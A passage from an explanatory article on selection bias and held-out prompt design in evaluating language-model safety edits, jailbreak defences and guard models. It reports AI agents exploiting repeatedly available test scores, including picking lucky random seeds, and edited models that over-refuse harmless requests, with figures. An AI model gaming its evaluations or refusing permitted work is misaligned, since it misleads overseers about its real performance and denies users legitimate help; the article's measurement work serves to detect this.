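A search can also select a submission that met a required limit by luck. In two larger runs, twelve agents spent a week improving models with 32 and 72 billion weights on ten safety measures at once. A submission failed if its rating for over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) was clearly worse than the original model's. On the larger model, a submission passed if the bottom of its rating's interval was no higher than 1.005. The winner's rating was 1.015, with an interval from 1.004 to 1.030, so it passed by 0.001. Every rejected submission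 that scored higher than this winner failed on over-refusal, and some also failed on mathematics.

On the smaller model, the lower end of the winner's interval was exactly at the limit. Both winners may therefore have passed partly by luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the verdict on the 72-billion-weight winner "carries real measurement noise".

Those two runs used Petri to score the submissions, so Petri was no longer an independent test. The same is true of another trial in the study, in which Claude Sonnet 5 tried over 50 ways to correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The best attempt closed 65% of the safety gap on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Because the 65% is the highest of more than 50 scores on that audit, the true difference between the two models is probably somewhat larger than seven points.

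### When the search has only one benchmark

Chen and colleagues also had agents optimize for a single benchmark. For jailbreaks, they ran three teams of eight agents on Phi-4-mini and scored one team on HarmBench, one on JailbreakBench and one on StrongREJECT. The teams trained and scored 453 models, 405 of which met the limits on lost ability and over-refusal. On its own team's benchmark, the typical agent's best method closed 69.3% of the headroom for HarmBench, 24.2% for JailbreakBench and 79.2% for StrongREJECT.

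Almost none of this carried over when the researchers measured each team's winner on three scores that its team had not used. For each team, one score rose and two fell, and the average change was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the three scores was the share of harmless JailbreakBench prompts that the model answers, so the average mixes safety with helpfulness. But since two scores fell for each team, at least one of the two safety scores must have got worse.

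At least part of this drop reflects a change in the population between the two measurements, rather than optimism. Luck on 200 or so prompts can't plausibly produce a gain of 70 or 80% of the headroom. The winners had probably learned to resist the attacks in their own benchmark, or to satisfy its judge, and would have done nearly as well on new prompts of the same kind. Most of the gain did not carry over to the new population.

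In an earlier trial on prompt injection, gains carried over to some benchmarks but not others. One team optimised against a single benchmark, Open Prompt Injection, and its best method closed 70.9% of the headroom there. On two other tests the method closed −11.9% and 2.0%, which the paper takes to mean that it was specific to one benchmark. But it closed 69.4% on InjecAgent, the hidden benchmark. If the researchers had checked only InjecAgent, they would have concluded that the method generalised very well.

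The jailbreak teams also show how a search on harmful prompts alone can go wrong. The models rejected for over-refusal closed 80.1% of the headroom on HarmBench, against 28.6% for the models that passed. On StrongREJECT, the figures were 95.2% and 43.1%. One rejected model answered only 6% of harmless requests, when the required minimum was 58%. A developer who ranked these models by harmful prompts alone would probably have chosen one that refuses almost everything. Its score would stay high on new harmful prompts, so testing on them wouldn't reveal the problem.

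### Two earlier automated searches

Anthropic published a related experiment, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in April 2026. Wen, Qiu and colleagues studied how to train a strong model when the only available labels come from a weaker one. They scored each method by the share of the performance gap it recovers, where 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher and 1 means it does as well as if it had trained on correct labels. Two of the researchers reached 0.23 after spending seven days tuning four known methods for predicting which of two chat replies people prefer. Nine AI agents reached 0.97 in five days.

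The paper describes its test sets as held out, and the agents never had the correct labels. But they could submit predictions as often as they liked and received a score each time, so the test sets served as selection prompts. Wen and colleagues write that a cap on submissions would have stopped agents from exploiting the scores only if it was very strict, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. They list picking lucky random seeds (the numbers that set the chance elements in training) among the agents' tricks.

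Some of the 0.97 must therefore be inflation, though Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) provides no way to measure how much. The paper also reports how two of the methods performed on other problems. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The second scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on coding.

The fall from 0.97 to 0.47 again mostly reflects the change of task. Wen and colleagues attribute the second method's failure to its reliance on the strong model's first guesses, which were much weaker for code than for mathematics. They also adjusted the methods' settings for each new problem, so selection could have somewhat inflated the 0.94 and 0.47 too. As with the jailbreak edits, transfer to a new problem is good evidence that a method works, but a poor measure of how much luck raised its first score.

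The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger commercial model, where it improved the score by 0.5 points, a gain within the noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78, so the trial provides little evidence about the top method, which scored 0.97. In the technical report, the researchers suspect that the gain was small because of how they elicited judgments from the larger model.

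A3, an agent Anthropic released in March 2026, uses its prompts more carefully (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, *A3*, 2026). It starts from one example of unsafe behaviour, proposes categories of prompts that might cause the same failure, and generates 20 harmful and 20 benign prompts for each category. It puts 70% of the material into training, 20% into validation and 10% into a final test. The validation prompts come from the same categories as the training prompts, but the final test uses separate categories that are meant to be quite different.

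A3 then fine-tunes the model 30 times with different settings. Zhang and colleagues select the versions with the best trade-offs between safety failures and false refusals on the validation prompts, then report their results on the final test. On sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), A3's version of Qwen-2.5-7B failed on 5.3% of the harmful prompts in the final test, missing the target of below 5%, and wrongly resisted on 1.1% of the benign ones. On a sycophancy benchmark from other researchers, the failure rate fell from 68.0% to 42.0%.

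This procedure separates selection from reporting, so choosing among the 30 versions should not bias the final scores. But it doesn't measure how much selection inflates the validation scores, because the validation and final test sets differ in content. For example, a rival method that the paper tested on jailbreaks failed on 19% of harmful validation prompts but only 12.7% of those in the final test, and its false refusals fell from 8.3% to 0.9%. The final test was apparently easier, although it was supposed to be more demanding. If an edit had been chosen because it scored well by chance on the validation set, the easier final prompts could have completely hidden the inflation.

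### A 57-point drop on new prompts

The largest drop in these studies was in guard models, classifiers that check requests before they reach a chatbot. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten of them on 1,445 prompts. About 1,300 came from public collections, and Young wrote the other 145 for the study. The model with the best overall score, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones.

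Very little of this gap can come from picking the best of ten models. With 1,300 prompts, a score of 91% has a standard deviation of about 0.8 points, so choosing the best of ten equally good models would add only a point or so. Young suggests the model may have trained on the public prompts, or on others very like them. Such memorisation can inflate a score even if nobody compares candidates.

But the new prompts were also different in kind. The purpose is usually explicit in public prompts, such as a request for malware, while many of the new ones hide it behind a plausible job or research project. In one of Young's examples, someone claims to work for a supplier and asks how to get access to the supplier database. A guard model might let this through because it has learned too narrow an idea of harm, or because the request really is ambiguous. Young wrote these prompts in styles he expected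 to succeed, and he acknowledges that the study can't prove contamination.

The mix of harmful and benign prompts also affects accuracy. More than a third of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones, so a guard model that lets nearly everything through will score much lower on the new set even if it treats harmful requests the same way in both. The accuracy of Meta's LlamaGuard-3-8B fell from 51.1% to 24.8%, but nearly all of that drop comes from the mix rather than from a failure to generalise. Calculating from the paper's accuracy figure for harmful prompts alone shows that the model caught about 22% of the harmful public prompts and about 19% of the harmful new ones.

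The same calculation makes Qwen3Guard's gap slightly larger than the headline figure. The model caught about 91% of the harmful public prompts and about 30% of the new ones. The cause must be memorisation, a narrow learned concept of harm, or harder prompts, and the study has no way to separate them. New public-style prompts, written after the model's training and just as blunt as the old ones, would have helped to do so.

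### Why large test sets gave reassuring results

Researchers in other fields have measured the effects of reusing data for longer, and their conclusions seem to conflict. In 2002, Ambroise and McLachlan re-examined claims that a handful of genes could identify cancers almost without error (*Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*). One of their datasets had 2,000 genes but only 62 tissue samples. Earlier analysts had used all the samples to choose the genes and left samples out only when testing their rule. When Ambroise and McLachlan chose the genes again each time they left samples out, the error was no longer close to zero.

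Kriegeskorte and colleagues later found the same mistake in brain imaging. Studies in both fields had few samples and a huge number of variables to choose from.

For years, image recognition researchers compared their models on the same public test sets, and many people expected the published scores to be badly inflated. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new images for two of these sets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy on the new images was 3 to 15 percentage points lower for CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points lower for ImageNet.

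They split such a drop into three parts:

old score − new score = (old score − true accuracy on old population) + (true accuracy on old population − true accuracy on new population) + (true accuracy on new population − new score).

The drop in accuracy from the old test set to the new one has three parts. The first comes from reusing the old test set, and its average for a chosen model is the optimism. The second is a difference in difficulty, and the third is ordinary sampling error in the new set. Recht and colleagues argued that reuse contributed little, because models that did better on the old images kept their lead on the new ones and usually widened it. If researchers had been fitting their models to the old images, the most heavily tuned models should have lost the most. Each extra point of accuracy on the old CIFAR-10 images went with about 1.7 points on the new ones. The new images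 seem to have been slightly harder.

Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues studied more than a hundred contests on Kaggle, a website where people compete to make the best predictions, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019). Entrants see their scores on one part of the test data each time they submit, while the final ranking uses a hidden part. The two parts usually come from the same source, which removes most of the difference in difficulty between them. The public and hidden scores were mostly close, and the study found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

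These results are good evidence about large test sets. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, researchers usually test on 50,000 from ImageNet, and many Kaggle contests have thousands of examples, but published sets of harmful prompts often have 100 to 500. The table applies the earlier invented assumptions (useless candidates with independent noise, each changing the label on 12% of examples) to test sets of different sizes. The last column gives the upper limit for a search that could have ended at any of a million candidates.

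| Test examples | Optimism, best of 40 (points) | Optimism, best of 400 (points) | Upper limit, a million possible endings (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.5 | 10.3 | 18.2 |
| 500 | 3.3 | 4.6 | 8.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 50,000 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Under these assumptions, even an enormous search on 50,000 images would inflate the score by less than a point, so this inflation could not explain a drop of 11 points or more on ImageNet. Finding almost no overfitting there is consistent with finding serious overfitting on 100 prompts, so the reassuring results alone don't rule out overfitting on small prompt sets.

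Inflation would be smaller than the table shows if the candidates' noise were correlated. But every pair of candidates would need a noise correlation of about 0.99 to reduce the inflation for 40 candidates on 100 prompts to the 0.7 points expected on 10,000 examples.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem in Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by asking people to vote between pairs of anonymous replies. Some companies could test several private versions of a model and publish only the best result. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions from Meta before it released Llama 4. They also submitted two identical copies of a model and got two different scores, so a company could appear to improve just by publishing the higher one. In practice the private versions differ, so some of the gain from choosing the best is real.

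### The comparison that is missing

Measuring optimism directly would require scoring one chosen refusal edit on the prompts used to select it and again on fresh prompts from the same source. None of these studies does this, and neither do the editing papers. Eswar and colleagues test their chosen edits on other benchmarks, but those differ from the original prompts in topic, style and difficulty.

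Chen and colleagues may be in the best position to make the comparison, because their agents trained many candidate models and they have released their code. With a label for every model on every prompt, someone could split each benchmark in half at random, choose the best model on one half and score it on the other. Repeating this many times would give an average drop in score that isn't due to a difference in difficulty. This would measure only the luck in the final choice, because the agents had already used scores from both halves to decide what to try next. To measure the rest of the inflation, the researchers would have to set some prompts aside before the search begins.

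## How to divide the prompts

Holding out prompts removes selection bias only if those prompts are new to the search. If a harmful request is on one side of the split and a rewording of it is on the other, some of the luck carries over. A developer should therefore divide groups of related prompts, not single prompts, and do it before scoring any candidate:

1. Collect all the harmful and benign prompts, and record where each came from.
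2. Group them into prompt families, so that paraphrases and near-duplicates of one request stay together.
3. Within each category of harm, assign whole families at random to fitting, selection or reporting.
4. Look for near-duplicates across the three parts, and between them and any other benchmark that will serve as a test. If a family turns up in two parts, move all of it into one.
5. Save the assignment, then start scoring.

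The team should draw the split only once. If it tries several random splits and keeps the one with the largest gain, it is again using its reporting prompts for selection. Fixing the random seed in advance makes the draw easy to check. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) did this for each of its 15 benchmarks.

GUISE, a set of 900 harmful requests disguised as parts of plausible tasks, can illustrate steps 2 and 3. In *REINS*, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2026) built it from 5 categories of harm, divided into 15 subcategories and 45 scenarios, such as money laundering, with 20 prompts per scenario. Holding out one random scenario from each subcategory would give 300 reporting prompts, spread evenly over the five categories, with no scenario on both sides of the split.

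A scenario is broader than a prompt family, since two prompts about money laundering can ask for quite different things. Holding out whole scenarios also tests whether the edit transfers to scenarios that weren't used to choose it, which is harder, and it leaves fewer independent groups to average over. But if the groups are too narrow, near-duplicates end up on both sides of the split.

### How a near-duplicate brings the bias back

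Suppose the invented team has 40 useless candidates, chooses among them on 100 prompts, and reports the winner's score on 100 others. But 30 of the reporting prompts are rewordings of selection prompts. The winner's gain on the selection prompts is too high by 7.5 points on average. If an edit always treats a rewording like the original, the 30 rewordings have the same excess, and the reported gain is too high by 0.3 × 7.5, or about 2.3 points. More generally,

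remaining bias = d × r × optimism,

where d is the share of reporting prompts that have a relative among the selection prompts, and r is the correlation between an edit's label changes on the two wordings. The team can estimate r from families within its selection set.

This correlation may be well below 1. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) fine-tuned models on either correct or incorrect answers and looked for a direction in their activations that separated the two. Each question appeared with both kinds of answer, so an ordinary split could put the same question on both sides. Keeping each question on one side lowered the AUC by at most 0.0192 (1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance). But on paraphrases of the same questions, the direction did little better than chance.

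The study suggests that leakage can be small in practice and that a grouped split can still miss a serious weakness, though the study isn't about refusal. If an edit is very sensitive to wording, putting paraphrases of the same request on both sides of the split causes little leakage, but users who phrase a request differently will get past the edit.

### Finding near-duplicates

Exact matching that ignores capitalization and punctuation finds copied prompts with almost no false alarms, but it misses reworded prompts.

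Word overlap divides the number of distinct words two prompts share by the number that appear in either. "Write a tutorial on how to forge a passport" and "Write a tutorial on how to forge a cheque" score 7/9, although they could reasonably count as separate requests. "Explain the steps for faking travel documents" scores zero against the passport prompt, although it asks for much the same thing. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that the prompts in AdvBench and XSTest have a highly repetitive structure, so word overlap will often flag separate requests in these datasets as duplicates.

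Embedding similarity can catch paraphrases that share no words. A small model turns each prompt into a list of numbers, called a vector, and prompts with similar meanings should get vectors that point in similar directions. But a shared topic also raises the similarity score, so a harmful request and its harmless counterpart may look like duplicates. Different disguises can lower the score for the same request, for example if one GUISE prompt hides it in a screenplay and another in a security audit.

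The median similarity between prompts barely reflects duplicates. Ding and colleagues embedded all 900 GUISE prompts and took median similarities of 0.16 to 0.27 within the five categories as a sign that there is no excessive duplication. But each category has 180 prompts and so 16,110 pairs, and if every prompt had an exact twin, only 90 of those pairs would be duplicates. It is more useful to find each reporting prompt's closest match among the fitting and selection prompts and sort these pairs by similarity. No similarity threshold can replace reading the pairs, so the next step is to read from the most similar down until the two prompts in a pair are no longer the same request.

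The search should also cover pairs of benchmarks, because benchmarks reuse one another's prompts. Han and Takahashi split each of their benchmarks separately, including HarmBench and AdvBench. Their two parts have no prompts in common, but a HarmBench prompt used for fitting could still closely resemble a held-out AdvBench prompt. Siu and colleagues guard against a looser kind of overlap by removing prompts tagged as hate speech or stereotyping from their refusal set, because other parts of their benchmark measure bias.

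### Dividing the benign prompts

Benign prompts need to be divided into the same three parts, because a limit on false refusals also affects which edit is chosen. When a benign prompt was written to match a harmful one, as in JailbreakBench and GUISE, both should go into the same part.

Kasliwal and colleagues chose the strength of each edit to refuse as many harmful prompts as possible while refusing at most 10% of benign ones (15% for health and legal prompts). In their results, one crime edit refused 10.8% of benign prompts, and two edits for sexual content refused 11.4% and 12.8%. They could not have chosen these edits if they had applied the limit to the reported prompts. This is some evidence that they used separate validation prompts, which their description of the data leaves unclear. It also shows that an edit can meet a limit on one set of prompts and exceed it on another.

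A limit set on calibration prompts can also hold on evaluation prompts. REINS has an optional gate that applies the edit only to prompts that look harmful. Ding and colleagues set the gate's threshold to catch as many harmful prompts as possible while opening on no more than 10% of the benign calibration prompts. On the evaluation prompts, it opened for 99.3% of the harmful ones and 3.5% of the benign ones.

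Beyer and colleagues note that measuring false refusals takes less compute than measuring most jailbreaks, since each prompt needs only one response. They suggest extending XSTest or adopting part of a newer set, CoCoNot, which has 1,306 similar prompts. A team with little computing power can therefore still use a large benign reporting set.

### How many prompts to report on

The number of reporting prompts depends on the smallest gain the team wants to be able to detect. Let q be the share of discordant prompts, g the true gain and n the number of prompts. The usual two-sided test at the 5% level counts a gain as real if it exceeds 1.96 × √(q/n). To clear that bar 80% of the time, the true gain must lie above it by a further 0.84 × √((q − g²)/n). Setting g equal to the sum of the two and solving for n gives

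n = (1.96√q + 0.84√(q − g²))² / g².

With 12% discordant prompts and a true gain of 4 points, n is about 590. The whole of HarmBench has 510.

| True gain (points) | Prompts needed, 12% discordant | Prompts needed, 20% discordant |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,350 | 3,920 |
| 4 | 590 | 980 |
| 6 | 260 | 430 |
| 10 | 90 | 155 |

Most public prompt sets are too small to detect a 4-point gain, and researchers often use only part of one. Beyer and colleagues list studies that used 40, 50, 100 or 159 prompts. In their example, an attack that succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts has a 95% interval for its success rate of 41.7% to 58.3%.

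The table assumes independent prompts. If the prompts come in families of k, and label changes within a family have correlation ρ, the required number grows by a factor of 1 + (k − 1)ρ. With families of four and a correlation of 0.5, it rises from 590 to about 1,475. It's simpler to keep only one prompt from each family in the reporting part.

Fitting may need far fewer prompts than selection or reporting. Siu and colleagues note that earlier steering studies used from 12 to over 1,000 prompts. A team with 1,000 independent harmful prompts might use 100 for fitting, 300 for selection and 600 for reporting.

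A set of 100 prompts is hard to divide. In the invented case with one good candidate among 40, selecting on 50 prompts instead of 100 lowers that candidate's chance of being chosen from about 75% to just under 50%. The average true gain of the chosen edit falls from 7.5 points to 4.6. The other 50 prompts then give an unbiased estimate of that edit's gain, but with a standard error of about 5 points.

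### When there are too few prompts

One remedy is to compare fewer candidates. With 50 selection prompts, the good candidate would win about four times in five if it were one of 5 rather than one of 40. The team has to narrow the list using earlier work or other prompts, and may leave out the good candidate. If it chooses one edit in advance, it needs no selection prompts and can report results on all 100.

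Nested cross-validation uses every prompt for both selection and reporting, but never in the same round. The team divides its prompt families into five parts, runs the whole search on four of them, and scores the chosen edit on the fifth. It repeats this with each part held out once, then averages the five scores. Varma and Simon tested the method in 2006 on simulated data with no real signal. Ordinary cross-validation made their tuned classifiers look better than chance, while the nested version gave error rates close to those on independent data.

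The amount of computation depends on where the candidate edits come from. The invented team computed its 40 candidates from other prompts and already has a label for each candidate on each of the 100 prompts. It can pick the best candidate on 80 prompts, look up its score on the other 20, and do this five times without running a model again. If the candidates had to be fitted on the same 100 prompts, each of the five rounds would need its own inner cross-validation. With five inner parts, each round would take 200 fits to compare the candidates and one more to refit the winner, for a total of 1,005. Choosing the final edit from all the prompts would take another 201.

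The average measures the search procedure, not any one edit. The five rounds may each pick a different edit, and the team's final edit, chosen on all 100 prompts, may differ from all of them. The method also requires the search to start afresh each round. A program can do this, but a developer adjusting an edit by hand can't forget what the earlier rounds showed.

The team can also write new prompts, preferably with the same authors and instructions as before so that they come from the same population. It should not tailor them to the unedited model, because some might then succeed partly by luck, and almost any change to the model would lower their success rate. For GUISE, Ding and colleagues had a language model write prompts and revise those that failed to get a harmful answer from Qwen3.5-4B, which raised the success rate from 78.7% to 91.3%. Luck doesn't seem to have inflated this rate,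 because switching off randomly chosen features left it at 90.4%, compared with 90.3% for the unedited model.

The unedited model explicitly refused only 3.7% of the revised evaluation prompts, so an edit could remove very few refusals. A reporting set should include prompts that the unedited model already refuses, because otherwise it can't show whether an edit makes the model start answering them.

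### One benchmark or two sources

If a team splits one benchmark at random, both parts come from the same population, so any drop in score on the held-out part is due to optimism or sampling error. But an edit that only recognises AdvBench's stock phrasing would still score well on held-out AdvBench prompts. Prompts from another source would probably expose this flaw, but a difference in difficulty between the sources could then hide the optimism.

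With enough prompts, the team should report the same-source and other-source scores separately. The gap between the selection score and the same-source score estimates how much selection inflated the gain, and the gap between the same-source and other-source scores shows how well the gain transfers. If the team can run only one of the tests, the other-source test is better for a claim about harmful requests in general. Its score is also free of selection bias, provided that its prompts don't overlap with the selection prompts and nobody used them to choose the edit.

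Recent work divides its prompts in several ways. Siu and colleagues don't benchmark edits that add refusal, but their split would suit one.

| Study | Division of the prompts | Protects against | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues (REINS) | Two thirds of each harmful set for calibration, one third for evaluation | Luck in fitting the edit and choosing its settings | Related prompts in both parts |
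| Siu and colleagues (SteeringSafety) | A validation set for choosing layer and strength, with types of harm balanced across the splits | Luck in choosing layer and strength | Transfer, since the harmful prompts come from one collection |
| Kasliwal and colleagues (C-Δθ) | Validation prompts for tuning, then tests on other benchmarks as well | Luck in tuning, and edits that work on only one source | Which prompts served for validation |
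| Han and Takahashi (Safety Direction Adapter) | About 60% of each benchmark for fitting, 40% for evaluation | Luck in fitting the edit | Choice among six versions, and transfer |

REINS raised refusals on the GUISE evaluation prompts from 3.7% to 63.7%, far more than luck or a few near-duplicates could explain. Ding and colleagues kept the same settings for AdvBench, JailbreakBench and HarmBench, which tests the settings on prompts from other sources. But a third of JailbreakBench is only about 33 prompts, so a refusal rate measured on them can have a standard error of almost 9 points.

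Kasliwal and colleagues have good evidence of transfer. Their crime edit raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on 500 prompts from WildJailbreak, a separate benchmark, from 32.0% to 83.8%.

Han and Takahashi state that their split tests generalisation only within each benchmark. They did not use the held-out prompts to tune the edit's strength, but they did use them to score six ways of computing the direction, and they featured most prominently the two with the highest overall gains on the smaller models. With about 1,700 held-out safety prompts, picking the best of six equally good versions would probably inflate the safety score by no more than a point or two. One of the two featured versions raised the average safety score of eight fine-tuned Llama models by 8.5 points.

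A later comparison in the same paper is more vulnerable to selection bias. Han and Takahashi took two models on which the edit had done badly, recomputed the direction using different benign prompts, and scored the new versions on the same held-out prompts. The original edit had lowered their scores for answering benign prompts by 4.8 and 4.2 points, while the recomputed edit raised them by 1.2 and 4.5. Because Han and Takahashi chose these models for their poor results, some of the improvement may come from bad luck in the first scores that didn't recur.

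Dividing the prompts does not protect against an unreliable judge. Han and Takahashi labelled each response by majority vote of three language models, which all agreed on only 22.4% of responses. Relabelling the same responses with a single judge could turn the average safety gain into a loss.

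## How to pin an evaluation and lock a holdout

Pinning an evaluation means using the same versions of its prompts, settings and judge for every run, so that a change in the score reflects a change in the model. Locking a holdout means setting aside the prompts used for the reported score, so that nobody choosing the edit can see them or test edits on them until the edit is final.

A team should score a pinned set after every change to notice when something has gone wrong. But it will tend to keep the changes that score well, so the pinned set becomes a selection set. A locked holdout also needs pinning. If the team scores its candidates with one judge and the holdout with another, it can't tell whether a lower holdout score comes from the new judge or from luck in the selection.

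### What to pin

| What to fix | What can go wrong if it changes |
|---|---|
| Prompt text and dataset revision, with a hash of the file | Someone corrects or removes prompts, and the two models no longer answer the same ones |
| Model version | A provider puts a different model behind the same name |
| Chat template (the markers that show a model where each speaker's turn begins and ends) | The model continues the request instead of replying to it |
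| System prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's request) | A default safety instruction raises refusals in one run and is missing from the other |
| Decoding: temperature, random seed, number of samples | Luck in the choice of tokens looks like an effect of the edit |
| Token limit | A shorter limit hides replies that apologise and then comply |
| Inference software and hardware | Rounding or padding changes an early token, and the rest of the reply with it |
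| Judge: version, instructions and threshold | A stricter judge makes the edit look weaker |
| Rule for truncated, empty or garbled replies | An edit that damages the model seems to make it refuse more |

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. With SHA-256, the usual kind, changing one character gives a completely different hash. *Know2Guess* (2026), a benchmark for finding the limits of what language models know, hashed its questions, prompts, settings and grading code before scoring the test. It accepted only runs whose dataset hash matched and that covered exactly the test questions. When a batching problem affected a run, *Know2Guess* discarded the partial output and restarted from the first question, so no file mixed replies from two configurations.

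Deterministic decoding doesn't make replies fully repeatable. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, ran Google's Gemma-4-31B on 4,800 test puzzles with one-letter answers. Repeating 20 of them on the same machine gave bit-identical results. But in seven of the 4,800, the leading candidates for the first token were so close that rounding could change which one was chosen. A different graphics card or software library might therefore change some replies. When Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, switched inference libraries, two replies that had repeated endlessly no longer did.

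Models that run on a provider's servers are harder to pin. *Regimes* (Nakajima, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 at temperature zero and still estimated that accuracy on the same kind of question varied by 2 to 4 points between runs. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) checked the model name returned with every reply and stopped the run if it differed from the pinned one. This check catches announced version changes but not changes behind an unchanged name. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that it could not rule out hidden routing between models in its tests of commercial systems. A team that edits an open model can pin the model itself but may still depend on a hosted judge. If the team saves every reply, it can at least relabel them all with one judge later.

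A token limit can hide failures that appear only in longer replies. Lazaridis and colleagues edited open models to stop them from repeating themselves, and allowed 1,536 tokens per reply. With 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, their two larger edited models often kept correcting themselves without reaching an answer. A safety edit could similarly delay a harmful answer past the limit without preventing it.

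The evaluation needs a rule for truncated and garbled replies because an edit can cause them. If the judge checks only whether a reply carries out the harmful request, a damaged model that produces nonsense will pass, and the team may count the nonsense as a refusal. Dropping such replies from the total is no better, since the edited model may produce more of them than the unedited one. It's safer to keep every prompt in the total, count nonsense as neither a refusal nor a harmful answer, and report how often it occurs.

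If a pinned item has to change, for example because a provider retires the judge, the team should rescore both the edited and the unedited model under the new settings. Comparing a new score for one with an old score for the other would mix the effect of the edit with the effect of the new settings.

### A holdout that the search keeps consulting

A holdout can gradually become a selection set, as in Nakajima's system, which automatically improves an assistant that answers questions about long chat histories. A language model writes a repair, and the system tests it on 50 questions. If the repair helps, the system tests it on 100 held-out questions and keeps it if accuracy on those doesn't fall.

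This filter was useful. In an early run, accuracy rose by 18 points on the 50 questions but only 4 on the held-out ones. In five later runs, the language model wrote 44 repairs, of which 16 reached the held-out questions and 14 of those passed. But when a run accepted several repairs, each was tested on the same 100 held-out questions, and the model wrote each new repair for an assistant that already included the accepted ones. Nakajima acknowledges that this can inflate the apparent significance of the final result.

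Repeated checking also did not guarantee progress. The check required only that a repair not lower held-out accuracy, so a repair with no effect had at least an even chance of passing. One run accepted six repairs, yet the final assistant gained only one point. Scoring a locked third set once, at the end of each run, would have given a final figure unaffected by this selection.

### How to lock a holdout

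The holdout stays locked while the team searches. The final steps are:

1. Name a custodian who holds the prompts and has no part in choosing the edit.
2. Write down the analysis: the main outcome, the formula for its interval, the rule for unusable replies, and the smallest number of usable ones that will do.
3. Write down what the team will do after each possible outcome.
4. Freeze the chosen edit. Hash the model file, the settings and the scoring scripts, and give the hashes to someone outside the team.
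5. Have the custodian check the hashes and then score the edited and unedited models, once.
6. Log every access to the prompts, including runs that crash.
7. Publish the result, whatever it is.

Sion followed most of this sequence in a study of whether a language model represents the options it doesn't choose. Sion trained a probe, a small program that reads a model's activations, to identify a step on the path that the model had rejected. The probe was trained on one set of puzzles, and a second set was kept sealed. The plan required the probe to beat four simpler methods, with the whole 95% interval for each comparison above zero. If fewer than 180 pairs of puzzles were usable, the verdict would be "insufficient", whatever the scores.

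Sion froze and hashed the probe and the comparison methods, even though the probe had done badly on the development puzzles, then opened the sealed set once. On 293 usable pairs the probe was right 2.0% of the time, compared with 19.5% for a method that used only the text of the puzzle and the model's choice. Sion published the failure, declared the sealed set "consumed", and used only the development puzzles to investigate what had gone wrong.

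An earlier run of the model on the sealed puzzles had crashed before processing any of them, so Sion archived that run and ran the model again. A rerun like this does no harm because nobody has learned a score. It still needs an entry in the log, because otherwise an outsider can't tell whether the first run crashed or gave an unwelcome result.

The seal's one weakness, Sion states, was that it relied on procedure, and encryption did not protect the data from an administrator. Because the study has a single author, readers have to trust the log. A separate custodian would help, as would having someone outside the project hold the only copy of the prompts. Access controls alone are not enough. In Anthropic's study of automated researchers, such controls kept the agents away from the hidden benchmark, but the human researchers still used it for selection.

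### What a hash can and can't prove

Preregistration means recording a hypothesis and the plan for testing it before the data exist, in a form that others can check. Several recent studies use hashes for this. Zhang tested whether language models could work out the laws of invented physical worlds, and put the predictions, pass criteria, prompts and judging scripts for each world in one file before running anything. The file's header contains its hash. Every time someone saves a change to the project, a program recomputes the hash and blocks the change if it doesn't match the one in the header. To correct a mistake, Zhang has to issue a new version, keep the old one, and report the change in the results.

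Checking the file against its recorded hash prevents a quiet edit to a criterion. Someone who controls the project could still change the file and the hash together, or rewrite the project's history. An outsider can detect that only with an independent copy of the original hash, for example in a public registry or a dated email.

The freeze also has to cover everything that affects the verdict. *Capability-Gated Conformance Testing of Quantum Error-Correction Decoder Libraries* (2026) covers a different kind of software, but the details it records would suit a safety edit: the location, purpose, size and hash of every file involved in a verdict; the version of every software library; whether the code had unsaved changes; and which earlier freeze the new one replaces. The freeze also includes the rule for which defects count, so nobody can reword it after seeing the results. For a safety edit,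 the equivalent is the rule for which prompts and replies count.

The timing of a manifest (a list of hashed files) matters as much as its coverage. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of how well language models answer questions from documents, has a manifest of 64 files that includes the results. This manifest can show that nobody has altered the results since the freeze, but not that the analysis came before them. When the auditors later added two models, they created a separate manifest for them and left the original unchanged.

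*PEN-STACK* (2026) describes software for AI agents that design changes to genomes. The project has 120 locked files, which anyone can recheck with one command. Of these, 116 match the current versions, and the other four belong to an early lock that the project has replaced. The project lists each claim's verdict next to the hash of the plan that fixed the claim. Two claims from the same plan appear together, one marked as a pass and one as a null result. Publishing the failures also lets readers see how many claims the project tested.

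A safety paper that describes its prompts as "frozen" should say when the researchers froze them and what they had already seen, because the word alone can mislead. In *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) fixed 64 test cases before running any model on altered versions of them. They note that this set was not preregistered, because they had already seen the labels and some models' earlier outputs.

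### The invented team opens its holdout

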